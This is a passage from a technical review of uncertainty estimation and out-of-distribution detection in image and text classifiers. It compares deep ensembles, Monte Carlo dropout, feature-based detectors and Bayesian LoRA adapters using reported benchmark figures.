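Larger networks may weaken disagreement as a signal. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, begins with a case that is easy to analyse. Take several ensembles of M networks each, and treat each ensemble's average prediction as that of a single member. The chain rule for mutual information splits the total:

total disagreement = disagreement between ensembles + average disagreement within them

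As the number of networks in each ensemble, M, grows, every ensemble's average probabilities approach the same limit, so the disagreement between ensembles goes to zero. If the probabilities have variance v across single networks, averages over M networks have variance v/M. By Jain and Bates's approximation, ensembles therefore disagree about M times less than single networks do.

Kirsch suspects that something similar happens inside a large network, where wide layers and pooling average over many units. An ordinary ensemble of such networks would then behave like an ensemble of ensembles. In simple networks trained on handwritten digits, disagreement fell as width increased, while accuracy stayed about the same. Kirsch accepts that other explanations could fit.

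Smaller disagreement does not necessarily worsen detection. Suppose disagreement is 0.04 on unfamiliar inputs and 0.004 on familiar ones. If both fall by a factor of four, a threshold of 0.02 stops working, but a new threshold of 0.005 separates the groups as well as before. Detection can get worse when the scores shrink by different factors. Kirsch's results are mixed. When 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 were grouped into larger and larger ensembles, the AUROC for detecting house numbers slowly fell. The AUROC for detecting clothing images rose slightly with wider networks trained on digits. The safest conclusion is that a user who moves to a larger model should choose a new threshold.

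Kirsch proposes breaking a large trained network into varied sub-networks and measuring their disagreement, which recovered some of the lost signal. In *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, Gillis and colleagues (2026) address a related collapse, in which several output layers share one network and learn nearly the same function. They penalized correlations between the members' activations. On a small image network, this raised the variance of the members' predictions on familiar images from 0.00005 to 0.0093, compared with 0.0221 for a deep ensemble of ten. The ECE fell from 13.5% to 9.0%, still well above the deep ensemble's 3.5%.

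On a larger network, the penalty gave an AUROC of 0.946 for clearly different images, compared with 0.922 for members trained to have dissimilar weights. For similar images, the scores were nearly equal (0.878 and 0.881). These results show that training can restore lost disagreement with little extra computation, but they don't test whether width caused the loss.

### Detectors that need only one network

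In Xia and Bouganis's test, the energy score of one network had a slightly higher mean AUROC than the entropy of five averaged networks, and it needed a fifth of the training. However, it did worse on unfamiliar classes that resembled the trained ones (0.760 against 0.797), which are harder to detect.

Other detectors use a network's internal features, usually the numbers that enter its last layer. The Mahalanobis detector computes the average feature vector μ_c of each class and the covariance Σ of the features within classes. It scores an input with features z by its distance to the nearest class:

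U(x) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

A nearest-neighbour detector instead measures the distance from z to its k-th closest training example. Both need an ordinary trained network and one pass over the training data.

*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) compared several of these detectors with an ensemble and dropout on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-100 images in the table come from 50 classes with no counterpart in CIFAR-10.

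| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, maximum probability | 0.859 | 0.827 | 0.914 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.875 | 0.839 | 0.905 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 0.877 | 0.878 | 0.893 |
| Energy | 0.838 | 0.855 | 0.948 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.607 | 0.575 | 0.856 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.850 | 0.849 | 0.991 |

The nearest-neighbour detector had a higher average than the ensemble across all three columns (0.897 against 0.883), but only because of the noise images; the ensemble was better on real photographs. The comparison is also uneven, because the single network was 87% accurate and the ensemble 95%, a much larger gap than averaging alone usually produces. A better-trained single network would probably have given the feature detectors better features to work with.

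Results from Ray's own detector suggest the same. It uses a small extra network, trained to recognise unfamiliar images, to combine Mahalanobis distance on features from two depths of a 93%-accurate network with two other scores. The main version's training included house numbers, so its high score on them is hard to interpret. A version whose only unfamiliar training images were noise still scored 0.922 on house numbers and 0.891 on CIFAR-100, both above the ensemble. These figures come from a single training run.

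Detectors that use a network's features fail when the network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same features as familiar ones, because no later calculation can separate them. Gillis and colleagues tested a detector that learns projections of the features that are close to zero on training data, and flags inputs with large projections. On a small network with 82% accuracy, its AUROC for images of house numbers was 0.223, meaning it usually rated them as more familiar than images from the trained classes. On a network with 94% accuracy, its AUROC rose to 0.792 for house numbers but was only 0.523 for classes similar to the trained ones, barely better than guessing. Scoring the direction of the projections instead of their size added 0.16 to 0.18 to the AUROC for similar classes on every network tested.

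## Text classifiers trained from scratch

A forum post on an unfamiliar topic may be harder for a classifier to detect as unfamiliar than an image of an unfamiliar object, because the post still consists mostly of ordinary words. There is also less evidence for text than for images. Ovadia and colleagues included one small text experiment in their 2019 comparison under distribution shift.

### Newsgroup posts

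Ovadia and colleagues used 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from 20 online discussion groups. They trained classifiers to sort posts from the ten even-numbered groups. The tests added posts from the ten odd-numbered groups and text from the One Billion Word Benchmark, an unrelated collection. Neither addition belongs to any of the trained classes, so both test OOD detection, although the paper calls the odd-numbered groups shifted data. The odd-numbered groups are the harder case.

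The classifier was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a text word by word and updates an internal memory after each one. It had only 32 units and read at most 250 words of each post. It labelled 95.5% of familiar posts correctly.

Ovadia and colleagues compared this network, with and without temperature scaling, with a ten-member ensemble and with Monte Carlo dropout at a rate of 10%. They also tried the two last-layer methods from their image tests, mean-field and dropout. They did not report results for a mean-field distribution over the whole LSTM, which had proved difficult to train. The sampling methods averaged only five predictions per post, compared with 128 in the image tests, which may have put them at a disadvantage to the ensemble.

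One set of plots shows accuracy on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar text, counting only the inputs on which the model's confidence exceeds a threshold. No answer to an unfamiliar text can be right, so if half the inputs are unfamiliar, an LSTM that answers everything is right only about 48% of the time. Its accuracy recovers as the threshold rises only if it gives unfamiliar texts low confidence. The ensemble had clearly the best trade-off. Both last-layer methods did worse than the ordinary network and made more confident errors, especially on the unrelated text.

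Histograms of entropy help explain the ensemble's lead. Most methods gave the highest entropy to the unrelated text, less to the odd-numbered groups and the least to familiar posts, but only the ensemble had consistently higher entropy on the odd-numbered groups. Temperature scaling hardly raised entropy on those groups. Dropout and the last-layer mean-field method separated familiar from unfamiliar text more clearly than the ordinary network did. For the last-layer method, this seems to contradict the accuracy plots, but the two are compatible because accuracy at a high threshold depends on a few very confident mistakes, which barely show in a histogram of all the inputs.

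*Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) still cites the 2019 comparison for the claim that ensembles usually beat dropout on OOD benchmarks. The comparison's only natural-language evidence for that claim comes from one small LSTM and one division of the newsgroups.

### Holding out one class

An insurer that answers its mail automatically might get a request to insure a hobby drone and reply with an offer of car insurance. Van Landeghem, Blaschko and colleagues (2020), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Probabilistic Novelty Detection in Text Classification*, use this example to motivate a leave-one-class-out test:

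1. Remove every document of one class from the training data.
2. Train the classifier on the remaining classes.
3. Test it on documents from all the classes, including the removed one.
4. Compute the correlation between the classifier's uncertainty and whether a document belongs to the removed class.

The removed documents come from the same source as the rest, so the classifier can't rely on a change of style or genre. This makes them harder to detect than text from an unrelated collection.

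The classes removed from training to test detection were neutral tweets in a three-class sentiment dataset, film reviews rated 5 in a set with ratings of 1 to 10, and news about acquisitions in a Reuters set with 48 topics. The sentiment tests are a little artificial because a classifier that confidently gives a 5-point review a rating of 4 is nearly right, even though it has failed to detect the new class.

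The classifiers were small convolutional networks, which detect patterns in groups of three, four or five consecutive words. Van Landeghem and colleagues trained some without dropout and some with a dropout rate of 50%. They tested the dropout networks with dropout off, as usual, and also by averaging ten random passes with dropout on. In the table, a higher correlation means better detection.

| Training and uncertainty score | Tweets | Film reviews | News |
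|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout: entropy | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| Dropout in training only: entropy | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Monte Carlo dropout: entropy of the average | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| Monte Carlo dropout: variance between passes | 0.07 | −0.01 | 0.00 |

Training with dropout nearly doubled the correlation on news, but sampling at prediction time then reduced it. The benefit came from dropout as a regulariser and not from averaging over plausible networks. The variance between passes, which is supposed to indicate unfamiliar inputs, was useless on two of the three datasets. (The columns should not be compared with each other, since a correlation of this kind also depends on the share of test documents that belong to the removed class.)

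With all classes included, sampling lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 6.7% to 1.2% on film reviews and from 3.4% to 1.5% on news, but raised it from 2.0% to 9.8% on tweets. Sampling raised average confidence on all three datasets, which is unusual for averaging and may be specific to this set-up. The increase helped on reviews and news because the dropout networks had been underconfident there. On tweets, average confidence rose from 58% to 67% while accuracy stayed at about 57%.

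### Combining dropout with an ensemble

That study did not include ensembles. Van Landeghem, Blaschko and colleagues (2022) added them in *Benchmarking Scalable Predictive Uncertainty in Text Classification*, which covers six datasets, some of which allow several labels per document. They used convolutional networks and pre-trained transformers. *Intelligent Automation for AI-Driven Document Understanding* (Van Landeghem, 2024) reports a total of 28 methods, including combinations, each run with five random seeds. The tests measured calibration on familiar text, performance on text from another domain, and detection of a removed class.

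One of the methods, Concrete dropout, learns the dropout rate instead of leaving it to the user. Ordinary dropout switches each unit fully on or off, so a tiny change in the rate p usually changes nothing, and gradient descent has no slope to follow. Concrete dropout replaces the switch with a smooth one. *Uncertainty Methods*, an online companion to the benchmark, gives the formula

z = sigmoid{[ln p − ln(1 − p) + ln u − ln(1 − u)] / r}

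where u is a random number between 0 and 1, r is a constant such as 0.1, and sigmoid(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)). A value of z near 1 switches the unit off. With p = 0.1, a draw of u = 0.8 gives z = 0.0003 and a draw of 0.95 gives 0.9994. Only draws close to 0.9 give intermediate values, so the unit is off about 10% of the time, as it should be. Because z now changes smoothly with p, training can adjust the rate along with the weights.

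The benchmark's new method trains an ensemble of networks with Concrete dropout and averages several random passes through each member. The reasoning is the same as for MultiSWAG. According to Van Landeghem, this combination performed best across the three kinds of test, even with fewer members than the other ensembles. If that holds generally, the method could reduce the amount of training needed, because extra dropout passes require none.

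Jordahn and colleagues' result with dropout ensembles on film-review sentences supports the same conclusion. But in both cases, much of the improvement could come from better-regularised members. The benchmark found that tuning the dropout rate to the task mattered for both single networks and ensembles. Averaging the same members with dropout switched off at prediction time would test this explanation directly. In Van Landeghem and colleagues' earlier tests, single networks had equal or better detection with dropout switched off.

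Pre-trained transformers did badly at detecting removed classes. Van Landeghem calls them severely underperforming and considers this a limit on using pre-trained models wherever new classes are likely to appear. The moderation site would face this limit if users started posting a kind of message that none of its labels describes.

### Three languages and smaller training sets

Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2022), in *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP*, compared LSTMs trained from scratch with fine-tuned versions of BERT. They also varied the amount of training data, in three languages:

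- In English, the models sorted commands to a voice assistant into about 150 kinds of request, with 10,000, 12,500 or 15,000 training examples. The unfamiliar inputs were 1,000 commands that fitted none of the trained kinds.
- In Danish, they marked names in news text, with 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 training sentences. The unfamiliar inputs were 109 tweets.
- In Finnish, they labelled parts of speech, with 5,000, 7,500 or 10,000 training sentences. The unfamiliar inputs included hospital records, forum posts, tweets and poetry.

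Only the English task classifies whole texts. The Danish and Finnish tasks label every word. Their unfamiliar inputs have the same set of labels as the training data, so these two tasks are closer to tests of distribution shift.

The table shows accuracy on the English task and the AUROC for separating familiar from unfamiliar text, for models trained on the largest training sets. For each model, Ulmer and colleagues report whichever uncertainty score worked best. Some models are missing for English because their training did not converge. DDU fits a mixture of Gaussians to the features of an ordinary network, much like the Mahalanobis detector.

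| Model | English: accuracy | English: AUROC | Danish: AUROC | Finnish: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 79% | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| LSTM, Monte Carlo dropout | – | – | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| LSTM, mean-field | 59% | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| LSTM ensemble | 81% | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| BERT, Monte Carlo dropout | 45% | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| BERT, DDU | 79% | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.61 |

The LSTM ensemble was best at detecting unfamiliar English requests and unfamiliar Finnish genres, but both BERT models were far better at recognising Danish tweets. The English result fits the finding that pre-trained transformers are poor at detecting new classes. However, dropout BERT's accuracy was only 45% and varied widely between runs, so its low AUROC may be due more to a failed training run than to a weakness of pre-training.

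In English and Finnish, the ensemble did best with a score based on the logits, K/(K + Σ exp z_k). For a single network, this ranks inputs in the same order as the energy score, because both depend only on Σ exp z_k. Xia and Bouganis likewise found that energy beat disagreement on images. Disagreement between predictions also seems to have been small in the text experiments. In the sample sentences that Ulmer and colleagues plot, most of the entropy came from the individual predictions and little from differences between them.

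The study's calibration figures for English need more caution. The adaptive calibration error, a variant of the ECE with bins that hold equal numbers of predictions, was 0.49 for the single LSTM and 0.09 for the ensemble, but this gap may not come from averaging. Reaching 95% of the probability took the 144 most likely classes on average for the single LSTM and only 4.3 for the ensemble. Averaging cannot concentrate probability like this, because if no member puts 95% of its probability on any four classes, their average can't either. The ensemble's members must have been far more confident than the single LSTM, perhaps because their training settings differed. DDU BERT's calibration error was 0.00, yet the classes that made up 95% of its probability included the right one only 82% of the time.

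### More data, worse uncertainty?

Ulmer and colleagues also used Kendall's τ to test whether uncertainty rose with the model's loss. On English commands, τ was 0.87 for DDU BERT, 0.73 for the LSTM ensemble and 0.66 for the mean-field LSTM.

For words in Danish news, DDU BERT again had a higher τ than the ensemble (0.56 against 0.44). On tweets, its τ fell to 0.25, while the ensemble's barely changed, at 0.45. Ulmer and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned models give better uncertainty estimates on familiar text and LSTMs give better ones on unfamiliar text. The Finnish results do not support the conclusion about unfamiliar text. DDU BERT's τ fell from 0.39 to 0.26 and the ensemble's from 0.29 to 0.19, so both lost about a third and BERT stayed ahead.

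With more training data, the models predicted more accurately and were generally better at separating familiar from unfamiliar text. BERT gained more than the LSTMs, most clearly in Danish. But its τ on Danish tweets was highest with only 1,000 training sentences. More data thus helped BERT recognise tweets but made it worse at indicating which of their words were probably mislabelled. Ulmer and colleagues saw weaker versions of this pattern in the other languages. They suggest that longer fine-tuning makes a pre-trained network lose features that would have signalled unfamiliar text.

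A less worrying explanation is that a model trained on little data makes more mistakes, including many easy ones that it is rightly unsure about. More data removes the easy mistakes first, and the hard ones that remain are more difficult to rank. In that case, a lower τ would not mean that the larger training set left the user worse off. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, and it provides little evidence about data scarcity in English, where even the smallest training set had about 67 commands for each kind of request.

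### The missing variational classifiers

Among these studies, only Ulmer and colleagues use a mean-field distribution over a whole text network, an LSTM, and it hardly learned two of its three tasks. In Finnish, it labelled 27% of words correctly, with an F1 score of 0.03 averaged over the classes, which is about the same as giving every word the most common label. In Danish, its accuracy was 93% but its F1 was 0.07, consistent with marking almost nothing as a name. Its AUROC of 0.65 on Danish tweets, which varied by 0.17 between runs, is therefore not evidence of useful uncertainty. The LSTM with Monte Carlo dropout had the same accuracy and F1 in Finnish.

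The code repository *bayesian deep learning text classification* reports that LSTMs trained with Bayes by Backprop came close to ordinary LSTMs in accuracy: 82% against 81% on film-review sentences, 81% against 83% on full film reviews, and 63% for both on Yelp reviews. Mean-field text classifiers can therefore be trained successfully, but these accuracies do not measure their uncertainty.

The studies give reasons to prefer an ensemble to the last-layer methods, and weaker reasons to prefer it to plain Monte Carlo dropout. They cannot show whether an ensemble would beat a variational approximation that had learned the task properly. Izmailov and colleagues' near-exact sampling beat an ensemble on film reviews. Some of the weakness of variational text classifiers may therefore come from the approximation or its training, and a better method could remove it.

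## Fine-tuned language models as text classifiers

The moderation site would probably build an ensemble by fine-tuning one pre-trained language model several times, each time with a new output layer for "abusive" and "acceptable". Every member would start from the same weights except in that layer, so the members may all end up in the same mode.

### How a shared start limits disagreement

Ensemble members fine-tuned from the same pre-trained network can differ only in their random output layers, the order of the training examples and the dropout noise. Fine-tuning also tends to use a low learning rate and few passes through the data to preserve what the network learned in pre-training, which limits how far the members diverge.

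Averaging members' predictions lowers the NLL very little when the predictions are close, because the reduction, called the Jensen gap, grows roughly with the square of the distance between them. Suppose two members give the true label probabilities of 0.80 and 0.82. Averaging these probabilities gives an NLL only 0.00008 lower than the average of the members' NLLs. If the probabilities are instead 0.71 and 0.91, which have the same mean but are ten times as far apart, the reduction is 0.0077, about a hundred times as large.

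Jain and Bates found that training randomness caused most of the disagreement among fine-tuned copies of TinyBERT, which left open whether there was enough disagreement to be useful. More direct evidence exists for DistilBERT, another compressed version of BERT.

### Image and text classifiers under realistic shift

Seligmann and colleagues tested ensembles and Bayesian methods on WILDS, a collection of datasets whose distribution shifts come from real applications. Five of their tasks involve fine-tuning a pre-trained classifier:

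- In iWildCam, the network names the animal species in photographs from camera traps, and the test photographs come from new locations.
- In FMoW, it assigns satellite images to 62 kinds of building and land use, and the test images come from different years.
- In RxRx1, it identifies which of 1,139 genetic treatments a group of cells received, and the test images come from new batches of experiments.
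- In CivilComments, it decides whether an online comment is toxic, which is nearly the moderation site's own task.
- In Amazon, it predicts a product review's star rating from one to five, and the test reviews come from people who wrote none of the training reviews.

The image networks started from weights pre-trained on ImageNet. Both text classifiers were DistilBERT models. The ensembles had four members on CivilComments and five on the other datasets. The table compares a single network with an ensemble on the shifted test sets.

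| Task | Accuracy: one → ensemble | ECE: one → ensemble | NLL: one → ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam (images) | 70.8% → 75.2% | 14.0% → 1.9% | 1.514 → 1.068 |
| FMoW (images) | 51.8% → 56.9% | 35.3% → 12.8% | 3.503 → 2.141 |
| RxRx1 (images) | 8.3% → 12.2% | 26.2% → 7.1% | 7.197 → 5.677 |
| CivilComments (text) | 91.6% → 91.6% | 1.2% → 1.0% | 0.207 → 0.204 |
| Amazon (text) | 65.5% → 65.9% | 6.7% → 5.8% | 0.815 → 0.800 |

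Ensembling cut the NLL by 21% to 39% on the image tasks and by less than 2% on the text tasks. The single-network figures are averages over several runs of the same kind as the ensemble members, so the drop in NLL is approximately the Jensen gap. On CivilComments the drop was only 0.003, so the members nearly agreed on the probabilities of the true labels.

Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the members of a text ensemble start close together and converge to the same mode. This can't be the whole explanation, because the members of each image ensemble also shared a pre-trained checkpoint and initially differed only in their last layers. The amount of training doesn't explain the contrast between text and image ensembles either, since the networks received 84,000 updates on CivilComments and 97,000 on iWildCam.

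The learning rate might explain the difference between the text and image ensembles. It was 0.00001 for both text tasks, 0.00003 for iWildCam and 0.0001 for the other two image tasks. Adam changes a weight by at most roughly the learning rate in each update, so a weight could move by about 0.8 in total on CivilComments and 2.9 on iWildCam. The image networks probably also had more to learn, because pretraining on ImageNet's everyday photographs is poor preparation for satellite images or cells. If these explanations are right, the text ensembles failed because fine-tuning hardly changed their members' weights, and starting from a shared checkpoint is harmless when training moves the weights far enough from it.

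Seligmann and colleagues did not test this, and they caution that the failure could be specific to DistilBERT.

### More accurate but more overconfident

On the text tasks, the same study applied the variational methods to the last layer only. The table shows the results under shift. Comments are grouped by the demographic groups they mention, and the "worst group" is the group of comments on which a method was least accurate. The other CivilComments columns cover all test comments.

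| Method | CivilComments: worst-group accuracy | CivilComments: ECE | CivilComments: NLL | Amazon: accuracy | Amazon: ECE | Amazon: NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 42.0% | 1.2% | 0.207 | 65.5% | 6.7% | 0.815 |
| Deep ensemble | 41.9% | 1.0% | 0.204 | 65.9% | 5.8% | 0.800 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 32.6% | 0.7% | 0.204 | 65.7% | 2.0% | 0.789 |
| SWAG | 44.8% | 15.2% | 0.396 | 63.9% | 3.2% | 0.840 |
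| Last-layer mean-field | 53.7% | 5.6% | 0.333 | 69.5% | 15.4% | 0.898 |
| Last-layer Rank-1 | 54.0% | 6.0% | 0.319 | 69.5% | 17.3% | 0.923 |
| Last-layer iVON | 48.0% | 5.4% | 0.299 | 66.1% | 5.3% | 0.794 |
| Ensemble of mean-field networks | 52.5% | 4.1% | 0.265 | 70.9% | 10.5% | 0.748 |

The mean-field network, trained with Bayes by Backprop, was four points more accurate than an ordinary network on Amazon and almost twelve points more accurate on the worst group of comments. Across all comments, its accuracy was about the same (91.8% against 91.6%).

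Its probabilities were no better than the ordinary network's. On the worst group, its ECE was 36.2%, against 35.3%. On Amazon and on CivilComments as a whole, it was much more overconfident than the ordinary network and had a higher NLL. A moderation site that used its raw probabilities to choose which comments to remove automatically would remove more by mistake than those probabilities suggest.

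The gain in accuracy probably does not come from averaging over weights. Seligmann and colleagues suspected that weaker regularisation was the cause, and a smaller penalty on large weights did raise the ordinary network's accuracy on CivilComments, but not to the variational network's level. They also found that last-layer versions of dropout and SWAG did no better than an ordinary network on Amazon. One would expect the variational network's higher accuracy and higher confidence if it had fitted the training data more closely.

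The last row of the table is consistent with that. Ensembling the mean-field networks cut the NLL by 17% on Amazon and 20% on CivilComments, even though the members shared a checkpoint. On Amazon, this ensemble had the highest accuracy and the lowest NLL of any method tested. The iVON results follow the same pattern. Ensembling cut iVON's NLL by 20% on CivilComments, where a single iVON network was much more overconfident than an ordinary one, but by only 2% on Amazon, where it was not.

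Seligmann and colleagues' conclusion that ensembles give no benefit when fine-tuning large transformers is therefore too broad, although it holds for ordinary fine-tuning in their set-up. Ensemble members that had moved further from the checkpoint may have disagreed more, and they were overconfident, so averaging had more to correct. Ensembling ordinary networks fine-tuned at several learning rates would test this explanation.

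Stein variational gradient descent, which trains several networks together and makes their weights repel each other, did not help much. Its NLL was 0.208 on CivilComments and 0.793 on Amazon, close to the ordinary ensemble's on both.

Monte Carlo dropout matched the ensemble's NLL on CivilComments and beat it on Amazon, with one training run instead of four or five. But using dropout at prediction time lowered accuracy on the worst group from 42.0% to 32.6%, a drop that average scores don't show. Reducing the dropout rate from 20% to 1% brought this accuracy back up to only 39.6%.

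The study reports that SWAG had the best calibration on text, and its ECE on the worst group of comments was only 19.7%. However, SWAG was less confident everywhere. Lower confidence improves calibration on a group where most answers are wrong, but it made SWAG badly underconfident on comments in general.

The study did not apply temperature scaling to any of these methods. Scaling would correct some of the mean-field network's overconfidence on Amazon, but it cannot give an ordinary network the extra four points of accuracy. The ranking by NLL could therefore change if a separate temperature were fitted for each method on familiar reviews.

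### A BERT ensemble with a shared backbone

More recent results on film-review sentences seem to favour ensembles. Gabetni, Curci and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned BERT on SST-2 and compared several kinds of three-member ensemble in *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers*.

The paper's own method, Hydra Ensembles, makes use of a transformer's attention heads. Each layer has several heads (12 in BERT), which work in parallel and combine information from different words in the sentence. Hydra makes three copies of one trained network, removes a different set of heads from each, fine-tunes the copies separately and merges them into a single network that produces all three predictions in one pass. One version removes the heads that matter least for accuracy. The version in the table chooses which heads to remove using validation data that include unfamiliar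 inputs.

| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | OOD: AUROC | OOD: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 92.6% | 0.27 | 5% | 0.702 | 71% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 92.6% | 0.31 | 5% | 0.722 | 67% |
| Ensemble of LoRA adapters (explained below) | 92.9% | 0.28 | 5% | 0.708 | 69% |
| "Deep ensemble" | 93.0% | 0.24 | 4% | 0.748 | 63% |
| One pruned network | 92.8% | 0.33 | 5% | 0.750 | 56% |
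| Hydra, three pruned networks | 92.6% | 0.24 | 4% | 0.776 | 55% |

The "deep ensemble" did better than a single network on every measure, but it is not a deep ensemble in the usual sense. To save computation, Gabetni and colleagues fine-tuned one shared BERT backbone and trained three classifiers on top of it with different random seeds. The classifiers receive the same features for every sentence, so all three will miss an unfamiliar sentence whose features look familiar. The gains therefore don't show that fine-tuning BERT several times produces usefully different networks. (Gabetni and colleagues also put the ensemble's cost at about three times that of a single model, which would fit three full networks better than three small classifiers, so the design is not entirely clear.)

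*Torch-Uncertainty* (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) reports identical figures for the single network, dropout and the ensemble. The two papers share authors and describe the same shared backbone, so this is one experiment reported twice.

The ensemble's lead in accuracy amounts to four of the test set's 872 sentences. Its lead in OOD detection is larger, but according to Lafage and colleagues, some of the unfamiliar inputs come from tasks other than sentiment analysis, while others are opinions about things other than films. A classifier of film-review sentiment could reasonably label those opinions, so they are closer to a test of distribution shift.

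Hydra's better detection comes mostly from the choice of heads. A single pruned network whose heads were chosen using unfamiliar inputs already had a slightly higher AUROC than the "deep ensemble" and a much lower FPR95. Combining three pruned networks raised the AUROC by another 0.026 and cut the NLL from 0.33 to 0.24. None of the other methods in the table used unfamiliar inputs to choose their settings, so the comparison favours Hydra on detection.

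### Adapting a large model with LoRA

Fine-tuning every weight becomes expensive for models with billions of them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the pre-trained weights and learns a small correction to some of the weight matrices. For a pre-trained matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, the adapted matrix is

W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α is a fixed scaling factor. The rank r is much smaller than d and k. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, while B and A at rank 8 have 65,536 numbers between them, or 0.4% as many. After training, the user can add the correction to W₀, so prediction takes no longer than before.

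A LoRA ensemble trains several low-rank adapters for one frozen model. Five adapters at rank 8 need 2% as much storage as the matrices they modify. But each adapter needs its own training run, and each prediction takes one pass through the large model per adapter.

The adapters have even fewer sources of diversity than fully fine-tuned networks do. Training normally starts with B at zero and A at random values, so BA is zero and every member begins as the same function. If the model classifies by predicting words already in its vocabulary, such as "yes" and "no", there is also no new, randomly initialized output layer to make the members differ.

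The random values in A still have some effect. Write G for the gradient of the loss with respect to the full matrix W. Ignoring the scaling factor, one step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η changes B from zero to −ηGAᵀ and leaves A unchanged, because A's gradient is zero while B is zero. The first change to the full matrix is therefore

BA = −ηG · AᵀA

If all the members see the same first examples, they have the same G. They still differ because AᵀA restricts each member's change to r directions, which depend on its random A. Training then moves the members along different paths from the same starting point to correct the same errors.

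In Gabetni and colleagues' comparison on SST-2, the LoRA ensemble hardly differed from a single network, with an NLL of 0.28 against 0.27 and an AUROC of 0.708 against 0.702. Their image tests show the effect of starting from the same pre-trained weights more clearly, because there they pre-trained and fine-tuned each member of the deep ensemble separately. On ImageNet, the single network and the LoRA ensemble both had an NLL of 0.71 and an accuracy of 80.7%, while the deep ensemble reached 0.65 and 82.2%. On CIFAR-100, the NLL was 0.25 for the single network, 0.22 for the deep ensemble and 0.26 for the LoRA ensemble. The members of a LoRA ensemble also have far fewer trainable weights, so the shared starting point may not explain the whole difference.

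### Learning a distribution over the adapter

Bayesian methods that are impractical for a whole language model become practical for an adapter because it is small. *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (Cong, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) compared three of them.

Laplace-LoRA trains an adapter as usual and then applies the Laplace approximation to it. To make predictions, it treats each logit as a linear function of the adapter's weights near their trained values. Cong and colleagues object that the method needs an extra pass through the training data and that its linear approximation takes too much memory when the model chooses from a whole vocabulary.

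BLoB uses Bayes by Backprop to learn the means and spreads during training. It gives each entry of A its own independent distribution and each entry of B a single value. The weights of the full matrix are still correlated. At rank 1, the change to the weight in row i and column j is b_i · a_j, so all the weights in a column depend on the same random number a_j and vary together. BLoB is therefore less restrictive than a mean-field approximation over the full matrix would be.

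IVON-LoRA, Cong and colleagues' method, replaces the usual AdamW optimiser with IVON, which learns a spread for every entry of the LoRA matrices A and B during training. After training, IVON-LoRA sets the 10% of adapter weights with the largest spread to zero.

They adapted Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with about three billion weights, to six sets of questions on common sense, school science and short passages. Each question has a few fixed answer choices, so the model acts as a classifier. The table gives averages over the six sets and five training runs. "Means only" uses the centre of the learned distribution, and "ten samples" averages the predictions of ten adapters drawn from it.

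| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA (AdamW) | 79.5% | 18.7% | 1.74 |
| Laplace-LoRA, correlated weights | 79.2% | 8.2% | 0.55 |
| Laplace-LoRA, independent weights | 76.4% | 19.9% | 0.69 |
| BLoB, means only | 80.1% | 10.9% | 0.65 |
| BLoB, ten samples | 78.4% | 5.4% | 0.52 |
| IVON-LoRA, means only | 80.8% | 13.3% | 0.80 |
| IVON-LoRA, ten samples | 80.7% | 10.1% | 0.65 |

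All three Bayesian methods had a much lower NLL than ordinary LoRA. BLoB with sampling gave the best probabilities but lost about a point of accuracy, while IVON-LoRA gained about a point but gave less well calibrated probabilities. Neither was better on every set of questions. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage and is the closest of the six sets to comment moderation, IVON-LoRA with sampling had an ECE of 1.2% and an NLL of 0.33, compared with 3.8% and 0.36 for BLoB.

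Most of the improvement comes without averaging over weights. Using only the mean weights, BLoB achieved 89% of its total reduction in NLL, and IVON-LoRA 86%. Variational training acts here mainly as a regulariser, making a single adapter less overconfident. In Seligmann and colleagues' experiments on CivilComments and Amazon, by contrast, variational last layers generally made the network more overconfident. The later methods, BLoB and IVON-LoRA, put uncertainty into adapters throughout the model, and their baseline was far more overconfident to begin with.

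That baseline is very weak. On the smaller WinoGrande set, where the model picks one of two words to fill a gap, ordinary LoRA had an NLL of 3.27. Giving both words a probability of 0.5 every time would score 0.693, which is also better than the 1.04 of IVON-LoRA with sampling. A single high temperature could bring the NLL of any two-option classifier down to about 0.693 without changing its answers, and the best temperature would do at least as well. The comparison does not include temperature scaling, so we can't tell how much of the improvement a user could get that way with almost no extra work. On image networks, Ashukha and colleagues found that a well-chosen temperature removed most of the apparent advantage of several single-run Bayesian methods.

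The two rows for Laplace-LoRA show that correlations between weights can matter. Dropping most of these correlations raised the average ECE from 8.2% to 19.9%. On the easier set of science questions, the version with independent weights had an accuracy of 80.5% and an ECE of 34.5%. Overconfidence can add at most the error rate, 19.5%, to the ECE, so at least 15 points of it must be underconfidence. BLoB and IVON-LoRA also treat the adapter's weights as independent but did not have this problem, probably because they add the noise during training, which steers the means towards adapters that tolerate independent noise. Laplace-LoRA adds the noise only after training.

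### Variational adapters in 2026

*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is a newer method designed to improve uncertainty estimates with less computation. It puts the learned distribution on small matrices that control the values of A and B, instead of directly on each entry of A and B. A further learned transformation makes this distribution non-Gaussian. The method adds about 420,000 parameters and takes about 1.2 times as long to train as ordinary LoRA.

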